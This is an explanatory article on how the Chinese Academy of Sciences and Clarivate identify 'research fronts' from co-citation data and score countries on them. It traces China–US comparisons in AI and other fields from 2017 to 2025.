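# The Research Fronts reports of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate: how they identify AI research fields and compare China with the United States

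## Origins of the reports and how a research front is found, 1965 to 2016

*Research Fronts* is an annual report that lists the most active and the newest specialties in the sciences and social sciences. Its producers look for groups of influential papers that later researchers keep citing together, and they treat each group as the sign of a specialty, which they call a "research front". A companion report scores countries on the chosen fronts, so China and the United States can be compared each year in artificial intelligence (AI) and other fields.

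Three organisations publish the series. They released the latest edition in Beijing on 3 December 2025 (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025). Clarivate, a company that sells research databases, supplies the citation data. Analysts at the Institutes of Science and Development (CASISD), a think tank of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, help to select, name and explain the fronts. The National Science Library, which runs literature and information services for the Academy, was Clarivate's original Chinese partner. The methods chapter of *2024研究前沿*, the Chinese text of the 2024 edition, lists no separate task for the library. It describes Clarivate and CASISD as selecting and naming the fronts together, with CASISD leading the analysis (Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate, 2024).

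### From citation indexes to a ranked list

The method is much older than the series. King and Pendlebury (2013), in *Research Fronts 2013*, trace it to Eugene Garfield, who in 1955 proposed an index that would let a reader start from a known paper and find later papers that cite it. Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information in Philadelphia published the *Science Citation Index*, now the Web of Science, in 1964. Garfield soon saw that the same data could be used to study research itself.

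Derek J. de Solla Price, a physicist and historian of science at Yale, gave "research front" its technical sense in 1965. He had earlier used the phrase loosely, for the leading edge of science and the people working there. This time he took the short-lived literature on N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that turned out not to exist, put the papers in order of date and traced which cited which. New papers cited recent ones heavily and formed a tight network with them. Price thought the research front of science as a whole was like knitting, divided by dropped stitches into "quite small segments and strips", each of them a subject. He thought anyone who worked out the nature of the strips might be able to chart the current literature.

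Price had no general procedure for finding research fronts. Henry Small, a historian of science who joined Garfield's institute in 1972, supplied the main part of one in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973). He defined co-citation as the frequency with which later documents cite two earlier ones together, and drew an example from particle physics. The Russian information scientist Irina Marshakova-Shaikevich independently proposed the same measure that year.

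Myer Kessler had already described an alternative in 1963, called bibliographic coupling, which links two papers when their reference lists overlap. These links are fixed once both papers are published, whereas co-citation links can strengthen or fade depending on what later papers cite. King and Pendlebury report that Small preferred co-citation for this reason, since he wanted a measure of scientists' "active and changing perceptions".

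In 1974 Small and Belver Griffith of Drexel University developed a way to group papers by co-citation, and in 1981 the institute published an atlas of 102 research fronts in biochemistry and molecular biology. The atlas was discontinued by the end of the 1980s. Small continued working on research fronts and later added them to Essential Science Indicators (ESI), a database built on the Web of Science and designed mainly to measure research performance.

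Thomson Reuters, which then owned the databases, published the first ranked list in April 2013. It chose 100 fronts from nearly 8,000 in ESI, ten in each of ten broad fields. The National Science Library joined for the 2014 edition, through a research centre it ran with the company. That edition had 100 "hot" fronts and 44 "emerging" ones, according to Research Information's *Thomson Reuters identifies 'hottest' research fronts*. The same partners produced the 2015 report.

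CASISD, which the Academy began to set up in January 2016, joined the project with the edition of October 2016. By then the Thomson Reuters business had become an independent company, Clarivate Analytics. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS and Clarivate Analytics Collaborate on Report Identifying Hottest, Emerging Fields* (2016), that edition covered 180 fronts, 100 hot and 80 emerging, out of 12,188 in the database. It also compared the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan. By 2017 the comparison had its own report.

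### How papers become a cluster

ESI clusters only highly cited papers, those in the top 1% by citations for their field and year of publication. It compares papers within the same field and year because biomedical papers receive more citations than mathematics papers, and older papers more than newer ones. The data for the 2024 edition covered papers from 2018 to 2023.

The next step is to count, for every pair of highly cited papers, how many later papers cite both. Raw counts favour famous papers, which turn up in reference lists of all kinds, so ESI scales them. Clarivate's *Research Fronts*, a help page for the database, gives the formula:

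similarity of A and B = (papers citing both A and B) / √(citations to A × citations to B)

Two papers count as linked if at least two later papers cite them together and their similarity is at least 0.1. Suppose there are five highly cited papers: A with 100 citations, B with 64, C with 100, D with 25 and E with 400. The table lists every pair that at least one later paper cites together.

| Pair | Papers citing both | √(product of citations) | Similarity | Linked? |
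|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | 80 | 0.30 | yes |
| B and C | 12 | 80 | 0.15 | yes |
| C and D | 10 | 50 | 0.20 | yes |
| A and C | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | no |
| D and E | 6 | 100 | 0.06 | no |

The procedure starts from one linked pair, A and B, and adds any linked pair that shares a paper with the group until no more can join. C joins through its link to B, and D through its link to C, so the core papers of this front are A, B, C and D. This is called single-link clustering because a paper needs a link to only one member to join. A and D are therefore in the same front although no later paper cites them together. Six papers cite E alongside D, three times the minimum, but E is left out because it has 400 citations, which makes its similarity to D too low. With only 100 citations, E would have had a similarity of 0.12 and joined.

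Chains like the one from A to D can grow until a cluster is too broad to be a specialty. ESI therefore limits clusters to 50 core papers. When a cluster exceeds the limit, ESI raises the threshold for that cluster in steps until the cluster splits. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 would cut the link between B and C and leave two fronts of two papers each, the smallest possible size. King and Pendlebury say that these settings came from trial and error.

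Small had tried a further correction in 1985, giving less weight to citations from papers with long reference lists. Mathematics, where lists are short, then stood out more clearly. The formula on Clarivate's help page uses whole-number counts instead.

Besides its core, a front includes the citing papers, which are all the papers that cite at least one core paper. They need not be highly cited themselves. The core is the foundation of the specialty, and the newest citing papers indicate where it is going. A paper that cites two core papers adds two citations but counts as one citing paper. For example, a front in the 2024 edition, on a chemical modification of RNA in plants, had 33 core papers with a total of 3,182 citations. China's 664 citing papers were 41.9% of the total, so there were only about 1,585 citing papers.

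Because the links come from what authors cite, a front can include papers from several disciplines. ESI assigns each front to one of its 22 fields, based on the journal that appears most often in the front.

### From thousands of fronts to a published list

Clustering produces far too many fronts to read. It yielded 13,318 for the 2024 edition, which published 125. In the standard procedure for selecting hot fronts, the producers rank the fronts in each ESI field by total citations to their core papers and keep the top 10%. They then merge the ESI fields into broad ones (ten at first, eleven in 2024) and re-rank the remaining fronts by the mean publication year of their core papers, most recent first. Finally, CASISD's subject analysts adjust the list and merge fronts that belong together, until each broad field has ten. Since 2022, the producers have used a modified procedure for mathematics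 and information science.

The numbers used in this method have hardly changed since 2013, but the order of steps has. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate Analytics' *Research Fronts 2017* (2017) describes taking the top 10% within each broad field after the merging, which makes it harder for a subject with few citations to be selected when it shares a broad field with a subject that has many.

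A high place in the published tables is a sign of youth, then, and not of size. The first front in the 2024 table for agriculture, plants and animals concerns the effect of microbes on plant growth. It had 1,217 citations and a mean year of 2022.4. A front on plant immune receptors had 5,736 citations and came fifth, because its mean year was 2021.0. (The decimals are fractions of a year: 2009.6 means roughly August 2009.)

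The citation filter also keeps out very new fronts. King and Pendlebury give an example from 2013. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, a front formed on the spread of radioactive material from the plant. The average date of its 18 core papers was July or August 2011. That was about as recent as a front can be, but its 253 citations did not put it in the top tenth of its field, so it was left off the list.

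The 2014 edition introduced the emerging category, which selects fronts first by age and then by citations. In 2024 the producers considered only fronts whose core papers had a mean publication date after June 2022. They ranked these by citations within each ESI field and took the top 10%. Fifteen fronts remained after the analysts' review. There is no quota per field, so clinical medicine had four fronts and mathematics had none.

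The cut-off date moves forward with each edition, but other parts of the rule have also changed. In 2017 a front qualified as emerging if its mean date fell in the second half of 2015 or later and it had at least 100 citations. Forty-three fronts qualified, 16 of them in chemistry and materials science. A fall in the number of emerging fronts between editions is therefore not evidence that science is producing fewer new specialties.

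Some of the published fronts get a detailed account of their content, leading papers, countries and institutions. In 2024 there were 28 of these: two hot fronts from each broad field and six emerging ones. For one of the two hot fronts, analysts go by the number of core papers, and pass over the largest front if an earlier edition has already covered it and its core has not changed much. For the other they use a measure of citations per core paper per year:

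CPT = C / (P × T)

C is the number of citations to the core papers, P is the number of core papers, and T is the number of years over which the citing papers appeared. A front with 3,000 citations, 20 core papers and citing papers spread over 5 years has a CPT of 3,000 / (20 × 5) = 30. If the same citations had arrived within 3 years, the CPT would be 50, so fronts that attract attention quickly score higher.

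CPT values from different editions are hard to compare. In 2017, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate Analytics defined C as the number of citing articles, which would roughly halve the result for the plant RNA front. They also counted 2012 to 2016 as four years, whereas the 2024 edition counts 2018 to 2022 as five.

### Where analysts' judgement comes in

Clarivate writes in *Twelfth Annual “Research Fronts Report” Highlights Hot and Emerging Fields* (2025) that identifying the fronts "does not depend on the judgements of human indexers or analysts", and that researchers themselves reveal the fronts when they decide what to cite. According to the methods chapter of the 2024 edition, however, analysts adjusted the list of hot fronts, merged some of them, reviewed the emerging fronts and named all 125.

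Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different stages. The 13,318 clusters follow from the citations and from settings that people chose: the 1% cut, the 0.1 threshold and the ceiling of 50 papers. These settings apply to every subject alike, and nobody at Clarivate or CASISD decides which papers belong together. People make judgements about particular subjects afterwards, when they reduce the 13,318 clusters to 125. The statement about independence therefore applies to the database but not to the published list.

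The producers have never hidden their reliance on expert judgement. In *"Wild-Type" Research Fronts as Defined by Peer Scientists*, Song (2019) reports that Bai Chunli, then the Academy's president, said at the launch of the 2017 edition that the team had relied on the judgement of experts in research, policy and information analysis. The 2017 edition describes one such decision in the social sciences, where the analysts had to choose between a front on electronic cigarettes and one on measuring the energy efficiency of whole economies. They called it obvious that energy efficiency mattered more in practice, though many public health researchers would not find it obvious.

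That decision determined only which front got a longer write-up. The analysts' role has since grown. In 2017 Clarivate selected the fronts and CASISD interpreted them; by 2024 the two were selecting them together. According to Clarivate's *2025 Research Fronts Report* (2025), three of that year's 110 hot fronts came from outside the ESI clusters, from another Clarivate database called Research Horizon Navigator.

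ESI labels its clusters semi-automatically, using words that recur in paper titles. For the published list, CASISD's analysts read the core papers, name each front and settle the name with outside experts. Clarivate counted six of the eleven broad fields in 2025 as having fronts with AI in their titles, but such counts depend partly on the words the analysts chose.

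## The country score and the machine-learning fronts, 2017 to 2023

Once the producers have settled the list of fronts, CASISD scores countries on it in the companion report. The first edition was the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate's *2017 研究前沿热度指数* ("2017 research front heat index", 2017), and the rankings in later editions go back to that year. For the 2017, 2019 and 2023 editions, Leng Fuhai of CASISD designed the index, and Zhou Qiuju, also of CASISD, analysed the data and wrote the report.

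The English edition, Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate's *2019 Research Fronts* (2019), subtitled *Active Fields, Leading Countries*, gives the score a grander name, the Research Leadership Index. Both versions define it as a measure of how active a country is in the chosen fronts, which is a weaker claim than leadership.

### The heat index

For a single front, a country's score is the sum of four shares:

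heat index = contribution + influence

contribution = share of core papers + share of citing papers

influence = share of citations to core papers + share of citations to citing papers

No share can exceed 1, so no country can score more than 4 on a front. Scores can come close to 4 when a subject mostly concerns one country. In 2017 the United States scored 3.90 on the social effects of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, and China scored 3.86 on the ancient geology of northern China.

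CASISD adds up a country's scores on all the hot and emerging fronts in a field, then adds up the field totals. It does not weight fronts by size, so a front with four core papers counts as much as one with 45.

The index uses whole counting, which gives every country with an author on a paper full credit for it. Suppose a front has ten core papers: three with only American authors, two with only Chinese authors, four with both, and one from Britain. The United States gets credit for seven papers, China for six, and Britain for one, so the national shares add up to 140%. The table adds invented figures for the other three shares.

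| | US only | China only | US and China | Others | Total | US share | China share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core papers | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Citing papers | 50 | 80 | 30 | 40 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Citations to core papers | 300 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Citations to citing papers | 700 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Heat index | | | | | | 2.45 | 2.25 |

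If the index gave each country half the credit for a joint paper, the United States would score about 1.83 and China about 1.63. The gap would still be 0.20, but China's score would fall from 92% of the American score to 89%. Joint papers therefore raise the ratio without changing the gap in points. The Academy and Clarivate used that ratio in 2019 to describe China's progress.

Real fronts show the same effect. Clarivate's *研究前沿2023* (2023), the main report for that year, covers a front on plant immune receptors with 49 core papers. China contributed to 22 of them, Germany to 21, the United States to 20 and Britain to 16, so these four countries' shares add up to 161%. Large collaborations can also leave many countries with similar scores. In the companion report, *研究前沿热度指数2023* (Zhou, 2023), China came first with 2.52 and France fifteenth with 2.25 on a front about the Event Horizon Telescope's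 observations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, so first place there means very little.

The 2023 edition counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China but lists Taiwan separately. This can substantially affect China's result in a single front. In a front on supply chain risk, for example, Hong Kong Polytechnic University contributed to six of China's ten core papers.

### From heat transfer to neural networks

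None of the 143 front titles in 2017 mentions AI or machine learning. Computer science shared a broad field with mathematics and engineering, and most of that field's ten fronts covered subjects such as heat transfer, gas separation and the mechanics of very small beams. The front closest to computing was about using biometric data to verify remote users. It had 37 core papers, 2,423 citations and a mean year of 2013.9. China scored 2.23 on it and the United States scored 1.11.

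In 2017, China also led the United States in the field as a whole, by 14.69 to 7.65. In 2019 its lead was wider, at 33.55 to 10.75 across 16 fronts. The 2017 lead was therefore not a lead in AI, and the 2019 scores still combined computing with mathematics and engineering.

By 2022 mathematics and information science were separate fields, and the producers tried a new way of choosing fronts in both. In 2023 they adjusted this second method and extended it to all eleven fields, alongside the standard one. The standard method begins with the fronts in the top 10% by total citations. The second begins with citations per core paper:

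1. Keep the fronts whose citations per core paper are above the average for the broad field.
2. Rank them by the mean publication year of their core papers, most recent first.
3. Have analysts judge whether each topic has significantly advanced knowledge in the field, and pick candidates.

The producers then fill each field's ten places from the candidates of both methods.

The difference matters most for small fronts. For example, one front might have 40 core papers and 4,000 citations, and another four core papers and 1,200 citations. The large front ranks far higher by total citations, and the small one may miss the top 10%. But the small front averages 300 citations per core paper, compared with 100 for the large one. If the field's average is 150, selecting by citations per core paper keeps the small front and drops the large one.

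This should help AI topics that grew from a few famous papers. The published tables do not show which method chose each front, but the sizes of the fronts are consistent with this effect. The ten fronts in the 2017 field had 33 core papers on average, and none had fewer than 13. The ten information science fronts of 2023 had fewer than 12 on average, and six of them had fewer than ten. The comparison is rough because the fields differ, but it is a reason not to attribute a rise in the number of AI fronts after 2021 entirely to growth in AI research. Analysts also have more say under the second method, because they judge a topic's importance in the third step.

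### The AI fronts of 2023

Eight of the ten information science fronts in 2023 were about machine learning or neural networks. The other two were about holographic displays for virtual reality and about surfaces that steer radio signals. AI also appeared in four other fields. The last two columns give the heat index.

| Front | Field | Core papers | Citations | Mean year | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
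| Federated learning for edge computing (training one model across many devices without pooling their data) | Information science | 22 | 3,682 | 2020.2 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Broad learning systems (networks that grow wider instead of deeper) | Information science | 6 | 1,053 | 2020.0 | 3.35 | 0.18 |
| Explainable AI (making a model's decisions understandable to people) | Information science | 4 | 2,900 | 2019.0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
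| Spiking neural networks and brain-like chips | Information science | 13 | 2,931 | 2018.6 | 0.85 | 1.99 |
| Deep learning for transmitting signals | Information science | 13 | 2,949 | 2018.5 | 1.74 | 1.66 |
| Generative adversarial networks (one network produces data, another tries to tell it from real data) | Information science | 8 | 15,051 | 2018.4 | 1.24 | 1.86 |
| MuZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm (learning by trial and error) | Information science | 6 | 3,607 | 2018.3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
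| Neural networks for reading brain waves | Information science | 9 | 2,531 | 2018.2 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Predicting protein structures with AlphaFold and other AI | Biology | 4 | 6,106 | 2021.0 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Extended physics-informed neural networks | Mathematics | 8 | 860 | 2020.1 | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Deep learning for high-dimensional differential equations | Mathematics | 7 | 3,448 | 2018.3 | 1.06 | 2.56 |
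| Recognising and locating fruit for picking robots (emerging) | Agriculture | 8 | 198 | 2021.9 | 2.94 | 0.21 |
| AI ethics | Social sciences | 4 | 738 | 2019.3 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Clarivate notes that reinforcement learning had already been a hot front several times, and that explainable AI had been an emerging front in 2022. The 2022 and 2023 fronts on explainable AI can hardly have had the same core papers. An emerging front's core papers must be very recent, and if the 2022 edition used the usual cut-off, their average date was mid-2020 or later. The average for the 2023 front was 2019.0. A topic's core papers may therefore change when it moves from "emerging" to "hot".

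No front in the 2023 list was about large language models, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. The data covered papers from 2017 to 2022, and the core papers in even the newest information science front had an average publication date in early 2020.

None of the 128 titles mentioned AI safety either. The nearest subjects were explainable AI and AI ethics. The most cited paper in the ethics front, from ETH Zurich, compared ethics guidelines from around the world and found them converging on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Of the other three papers, one set out a framework for AI ethics, one evaluated existing guidelines, and one looked at how to turn principles into practice.

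Neither China nor the United States was prominent in the explainable AI and AI ethics fronts. On explainable AI, France ranked second, the United States sixth and China seventh. On AI ethics, Britain ranked second, Germany third, the United States fourth and China twelfth. Of the papers citing the ethics front's core papers, 144 came from Britain, 132 from the United States and 34 from China. The exact ranks are fragile because each front had only four core papers, so a country credited with one more of them would gain 0.25 in its score before any citations were counted.

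### Who led in information science

China came first in information science in 2023, with 12.55 points to 12.08 for the United States. That 0.47-point lead depended on one small front, broad learning systems, where China was 3.17 points ahead. Without it, the United States would have led the field by 11.90 to 9.20. The front had 1,053 citations, about a fourteenth as many as the front on generative adversarial networks, but the two counted equally in the score. Over all 13 fronts in the table, the United States was slightly ahead, by 16.58 to 15.89.

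The four shares give a more useful picture than the total, because the two countries earned their points in different ways:

| Information science, 2023 | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Share of core papers | 2.78 | 3.66 |
| Share of citing papers | 4.82 | 1.94 |
| Share of citations to core papers | 2.25 | 4.43 |
| Share of citations to citing papers | 2.69 | 2.05 |

The United States had more of the core papers and nearly twice China's share of the citations to them, but China had two and a half times the American share of the citing papers. On the generative adversarial networks front, for example, the United States ranked first and China third, although China contributed to 54.4% of the citing papers, against 20.4% for the United States, and all ten of the institutions with the most citing papers were Chinese. One core paper, from Google, had 12,747 of the front's 15,051 citations.

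China ranked in the top three on nine of the field's ten fronts and the United States on seven, but the United States ranked first on four and China on three. China's narrow lead in the total therefore reflects activity across many fronts, much of it following up ideas that first appeared in papers from other countries.

### What moves the rankings

The United States led the overall table in all four of the editions below. The 2018 figures come from *2018研究前沿热度指数* (2018).

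| Edition | Fronts | US | China | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 143 | 281.11 | 118.84 | 42% |
| 2018 | 138 | 227.39 | 118.38 | 52% |
| 2019 | 137 | 204.89 | 139.68 | 68% |
| 2023 | 128 | 207.71 | 135.81 | 65% |

The gap between the American and Chinese scores shrank by 97 points in two years, and in 2019 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate called China's progress "obvious". Most of the change came from the American score, which fell by 76 points, while China's rose by only 21. Nearly all of China's gain was in contribution, which rose from 61.05 to 81.70, and its influence barely moved, from 57.79 to 57.98. China was producing a larger share of the papers, but its share of the citations had not risen to match.

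China's total score was a slightly smaller percentage of the American total in 2023 than in 2019, but China led more fields. It ranked first in two of ten fields in 2017, three of ten in 2019, four of eleven in 2022 (Zhang, 2022, *China leads in 4 frontier scientific areas*, China Daily), and five of eleven in 2023. Its 2023 leads in information science and the social sciences were very small. In the social sciences, China had 11.87 points and the United States had 11.66.

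Because every edition scores a new set of fronts, a country can also move up or down without much change in its research. China's rank in clinical medicine is the best example:

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The country's rank in medical research rose from twelfth in the world to first in a year and fell back to ninth two years later, which is too fast to reflect changes in the research itself. Zhou attributes the jump to the large share of Covid-19 research among the fronts of 2021 and 2022.

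That is probably right, but the amount of Covid-19 research cannot be the whole explanation. Four of the ten hot fronts in clinical medicine in 2023 were still about the disease: early antiviral treatment, anticoagulants for severe cases, blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, and the safety and effectiveness of vaccines. China ranked 12th, 26th, 12th and 11th, respectively. A likely reason is that the first influential Covid-19 papers described patients in Chinese hospitals, while many of the later ones reported on drugs and vaccines developed and tested elsewhere.

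## AI fronts across the sciences and a narrowing gap, 2024 to 2026

Sixteen of the 125 fronts in the 2024 edition were about machine learning or neural networks, up from 13 of 128 the year before. Seven of the 16 were in information science and nine in five other fields. The 2024 companion report gives the heat index for each.

| Front | Field | Core papers | Citations | Mean year | China | US | First place |
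|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for the directed evolution of proteins | Information science | 19 | 2,990 | 2020.6 | 0.38 | 2.18 | US |
| Energy-efficient federated learning in wireless networks | Information science | 22 | 5,940 | 2020.4 | 1.82 | 1.36 | China |
| Person re-identification (recognising the same person on different cameras) | Information science | 25 | 3,899 | 2020.3 | 3.03 | 0.42 | China |
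| Explainable AI | Information science | 17 | 9,871 | 2019.8 | 0.48 | 1.16 | US |
| Deep transfer learning for fault diagnosis | Information science | 14 | 4,152 | 2019.4 | 3.19 | 0.47 | China |
| Neuromorphic (brain-like) computing | Information science | 15 | 4,364 | 2018.9 | 0.88 | 1.94 | US |
| Memristor hardware for neural networks | Information science | 10 | 3,684 | 2018.8 | 1.44 | 2.47 | US |
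| Predicting protein structures with AI | Biology | 5 | 16,580 | 2021.2 | 0.32 | 1.18 | Britain |
| AI in dentistry | Clinical medicine | 36 | 2,958 | 2021.2 | 0.55 | 1.24 | US |
| Detecting single trees and identifying their species with neural networks | Agriculture | 18 | 1,818 | 2020.7 | 1.26 | 0.78 | China |
| Transfer learning for classifying crops and detecting crop disease (emerging) | Agriculture | 5 | 150 | 2023.0 | 0.72 | 1.38 | Saudi Arabia |
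| Deep learning for partial differential equations | Mathematics | 9 | 7,300 | 2019.2 | 1.11 | 2.55 | US |
| Deep networks for high-dimensional data and approximating functions | Mathematics | 3 | 331 | 2018.7 | 0.46 | 0.62 | Germany |
| Deep learning for financial forecasting and asset pricing | Social sciences | 14 | 2,085 | 2020.2 | 1.52 | 2.52 | US |
| AI ethics guidelines | Social sciences | 5 | 1,286 | 2019.2 | 0.13 | 0.87 | Britain |
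| Generative AI in education (emerging) | Social sciences | 15 | 257 | 2023.0 | 1.31 | 1.02 | China |

Directed evolution improves a protein through repeated rounds of mutation and selection, and machine learning helps predict which variants are worth testing. Transfer learning reuses what a model has learned on one task for another task that has little labelled data. A memristor is an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store the numerical weights of a neural network.

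The United States scored 22.16 on the 16 fronts together and China scored 18.60. In 2023 the two had been almost level on AI, at 16.58 and 15.89. The American lead on AI fronts therefore grew in 2024, although the American lead across all fronts shrank. This result depends partly on which fronts count as AI. The table leaves out three borderline fronts: optimisation with Gaussian processes (a statistical method common in machine learning), wearable ultrasound devices that use deep learning to read their signals, and the management of gig workers by algorithm. The United States ranked first on all three, so including them would widen its lead.

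No title in 2024 mentions AI safety. Explainable AI and AI ethics were again the closest subjects. The only generative AI front was the one on education, and it was still very small, averaging 17 citations per core paper.

### China's lead in information science

In information science itself, China led the United States by 17.45 points to 12.17 in 2024, up from a lead of only 0.47 points in 2023. It ranked first on five of the ten fronts and in the top three on all of them. Three of the ten were about communications: drones in wireless networks, surfaces that steer radio signals, and systems that use the same signals for sensing and for sending data. The comparison between the two countries changes considerably when these are separated from the AI fronts.

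| Information science, 2024 | Fronts | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | 3 | 6.24 | 2.18 |
| Hardware for neural networks | 2 | 2.32 | 4.41 |
| Other AI | 5 | 8.90 | 5.59 |

Communications accounted for about three quarters of China's lead. China led by only 11.22 to 10.00 on the seven AI fronts, and that lead came from person re-identification and fault diagnosis. The United States led by 9.11 to 5.00 on the other five AI fronts. It ranked first on four fronts in the field, all of them AI fronts.

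China had also improved on the shares that make up the score. In 2023 it trailed the United States on core papers and had about half the American share of the citations to them. In 2024 it led on core papers, by 4.95 to 4.17, and was almost level on citations, with 4.62 to 4.73. Most of the fronts had changed between the two editions, so a fairer comparison uses the five AI topics that appeared in both, including two from outside information science.

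| Topic | China 2023 | China 2024 | US 2023 | US 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | 1.61 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| Explainable AI | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Brain-like computing | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Protein structure prediction | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| AI ethics | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Total | 3.11 | 3.63 | 5.77 | 6.51 |

China's total hardly changed relative to the American total, going from 54% of it in 2023 to 56% in 2024. China's much larger lead in information science came mainly from new topics in which it was already strong.

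The core papers changed even for these topics. Explainable AI had four core papers in 2023 and 17 in 2024. The United States rose from sixth place to first and China from seventh to second, probably because the larger core included more of their papers.

### Protein structures and other fields

Protein structure prediction shows how differently the countries could rank when AI research was done outside information science. The topic was an emerging front in 2022 and a hot front in 2023 and 2024. In their main report for 2024, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Clarivate describe it as a technical leap that changed how biologists work. Between the last two editions, the number of core papers grew only from four to five, but their citations rose from 6,106 to 16,580. Only two of the 125 fronts had more citations, and each had at least 40 core papers.

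Britain came first with 2.07, ahead of the United States in third place with 1.18 and Germany in fourth with 0.52. China came ninth with 0.32. It had at most one of the five core papers, since two would have added 0.40 to its score on their own. AlphaFold, the best-known system of this kind, probably explains much of Britain's lead. Its developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London, and the index credits papers to the countries listed on them, regardless of who owns the laboratory.

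China was also weak on the directed evolution of proteins, which the producers classified under information science. China scored 0.70 on the two protein fronts combined, compared with 3.36 for the United States.

In agriculture, by contrast, China and Saudi Arabia each came first in a front. China led on tree detection, where researchers apply neural networks to high-resolution images taken from above. Saudi Arabia led on crop classification and disease with 2.55, a very high score for a country that ranked outside the top 15 overall. The core papers in that front test whether transfer learning helps a model identify fruit, judge its ripeness or recognise crop diseases. The front had only five core papers, with 150 citations in all, yet it counted as much in the totals as protein structure prediction.

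In clinical medicine, the United States ranked first, Germany second and China fourth in research on AI in dentistry. The analysts expected AI to become a new hot area of clinical research, and by the next edition it had.

### The overall scores in 2024

Across all 125 fronts, the United States scored 193.69 and China 152.19. China's score was 79% of the US total, up from 65% in 2023. The United States ranked first on 71 fronts and China on 39.

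China trailed the United States by much more in citations than in papers. It was about 10 points behind in contribution (88.24 to 98.53) and about 31 points behind in influence (63.95 to 95.16). Adding up the four shares from the eleven field tables shows where the difference arose. The percentages are averages per front.

| All fields, 2024 | US | China | US average | China average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
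| Share of core papers | 62.74 | 42.57 | 50% | 34% |
| Share of citing papers | 35.77 | 45.67 | 29% | 37% |
| Share of citations to core papers | 67.55 | 40.28 | 54% | 32% |
| Share of citations to citing papers | 27.62 | 23.67 | 22% | 19% |

China was therefore behind on core papers but ahead on the papers that cite them, as it had been in information science in 2023. Nearly all of the gap in influence came from citations to core papers. American authors contributed to half of the core papers on an average front, and those papers received slightly more than half of the citations.

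The figures in the last row look too low. In chemistry and materials science, for example, the shares of citing papers for China, the United States, South Korea, Germany and Britain add up to 94%, but their shares of the citations to those papers add up to only 50%. This is hard to reconcile with whole counting, under which all national shares should add up to at least 100%. No other country had more than Germany's 3% of the citations, so reaching 100% would take at least 17 more countries at Germany's level. Any error would make little difference to the gap between China and the United States, because citations to core papers account for 27 of the 31 points.

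China's strength was also concentrated in a few fields. It scored 29.48 in chemistry and materials science and 22.21 in agriculture, against 9.72 and 8.44 for the United States. China earned a third of its points and 18 of its 39 first places in these two fields. If they are excluded for both countries, China's total falls from 79% to 57% of the American total. In clinical medicine, the United States ranked first on 12 of 14 fronts and China on none.

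### The 2025 edition

The 2025 edition covered 128 fronts, 110 hot and 18 emerging. According to China Daily's *China narrows scientific research lead held by United States* (2025), it used highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024. The producers started from 13,830 fronts, the number given on Clarivate's page for the report and in the company's Chinese press release, reprinted in 山东工商学院图书馆's *学科前沿快报* (2025), a university library newsletter. A newspaper report by 陆 (2025), *我国6个领域研究前沿热度指数,排名世界第一*, instead gives 13,318, which was the 2024 figure. A Clarivate blog post gives a rough figure of "more than 12,000".

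AI was much more prominent among the emerging fronts than before. Yang Fan, a deputy director at CASISD, said that more than half of the 18 were related to AI. Judging by their titles, only one of 18 was about AI in 2023 and two of 15 in 2024. Yang may have also counted fronts that don't mention AI in their titles, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The producers highlighted three of these fronts:

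- ChatGPT and other large language models in medicine and health care
- AI for predicting and designing the structures of biomolecular complexes, which consist of several molecules bound together
- generative AI in business, including how to manage its risks

Clinical medicine had seven emerging fronts, and Li Shao of Tsinghua University told China Daily that four of them were about large AI models in health care. A year earlier the field had four emerging fronts, and none of their titles mentioned AI.

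The timing helps explain the change. The cut-off date for emerging fronts in the 2024 report fell five months before ChatGPT came out. If the producers set the next cut-off a year later, as usual, the core papers in the 2025 emerging fronts had an average date of mid-2023 or later, when research on ChatGPT was growing quickly.

AI also spread to more fields. Clarivate counted six fields with AI in the title of at least one front, compared with four in the Chinese titles of 2024: biology, clinical medicine, information science and the social sciences. The 2024 count leaves out agriculture and mathematics, which also had AI fronts that year, because their titles referred to "deep learning" or "neural networks" instead of "AI".

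The United States remained first overall and China second, and Clarivate (2025) reported that the gap between them had narrowed. The announcements give ranks and percentages but not scores, so they do not show how much it narrowed. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *2025 Research Fronts Released* (2025), the United States ranked first on over 50% of the fronts and China on over 40%. China therefore had at least 52 first places, compared with 39 in 2024. Britain and Germany kept third and fourth place, and Canada replaced France in fifth.

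China led six fields and the United States five. China's ranks in the two years were:

| Field | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, plants and animals | 1 | 1 |
| Chemistry and materials science | 1 | 1 |
| Physics | 1 | 1 |
| Information science | 1 | 1 |
| Ecology and environment | 2 | 1 |
| Social sciences | 3 | 1 |
| Biology | 2 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 2 |
| Earth sciences | 4 | 2 |
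| Clinical medicine | 6 | 4 |
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 6 | 5 |

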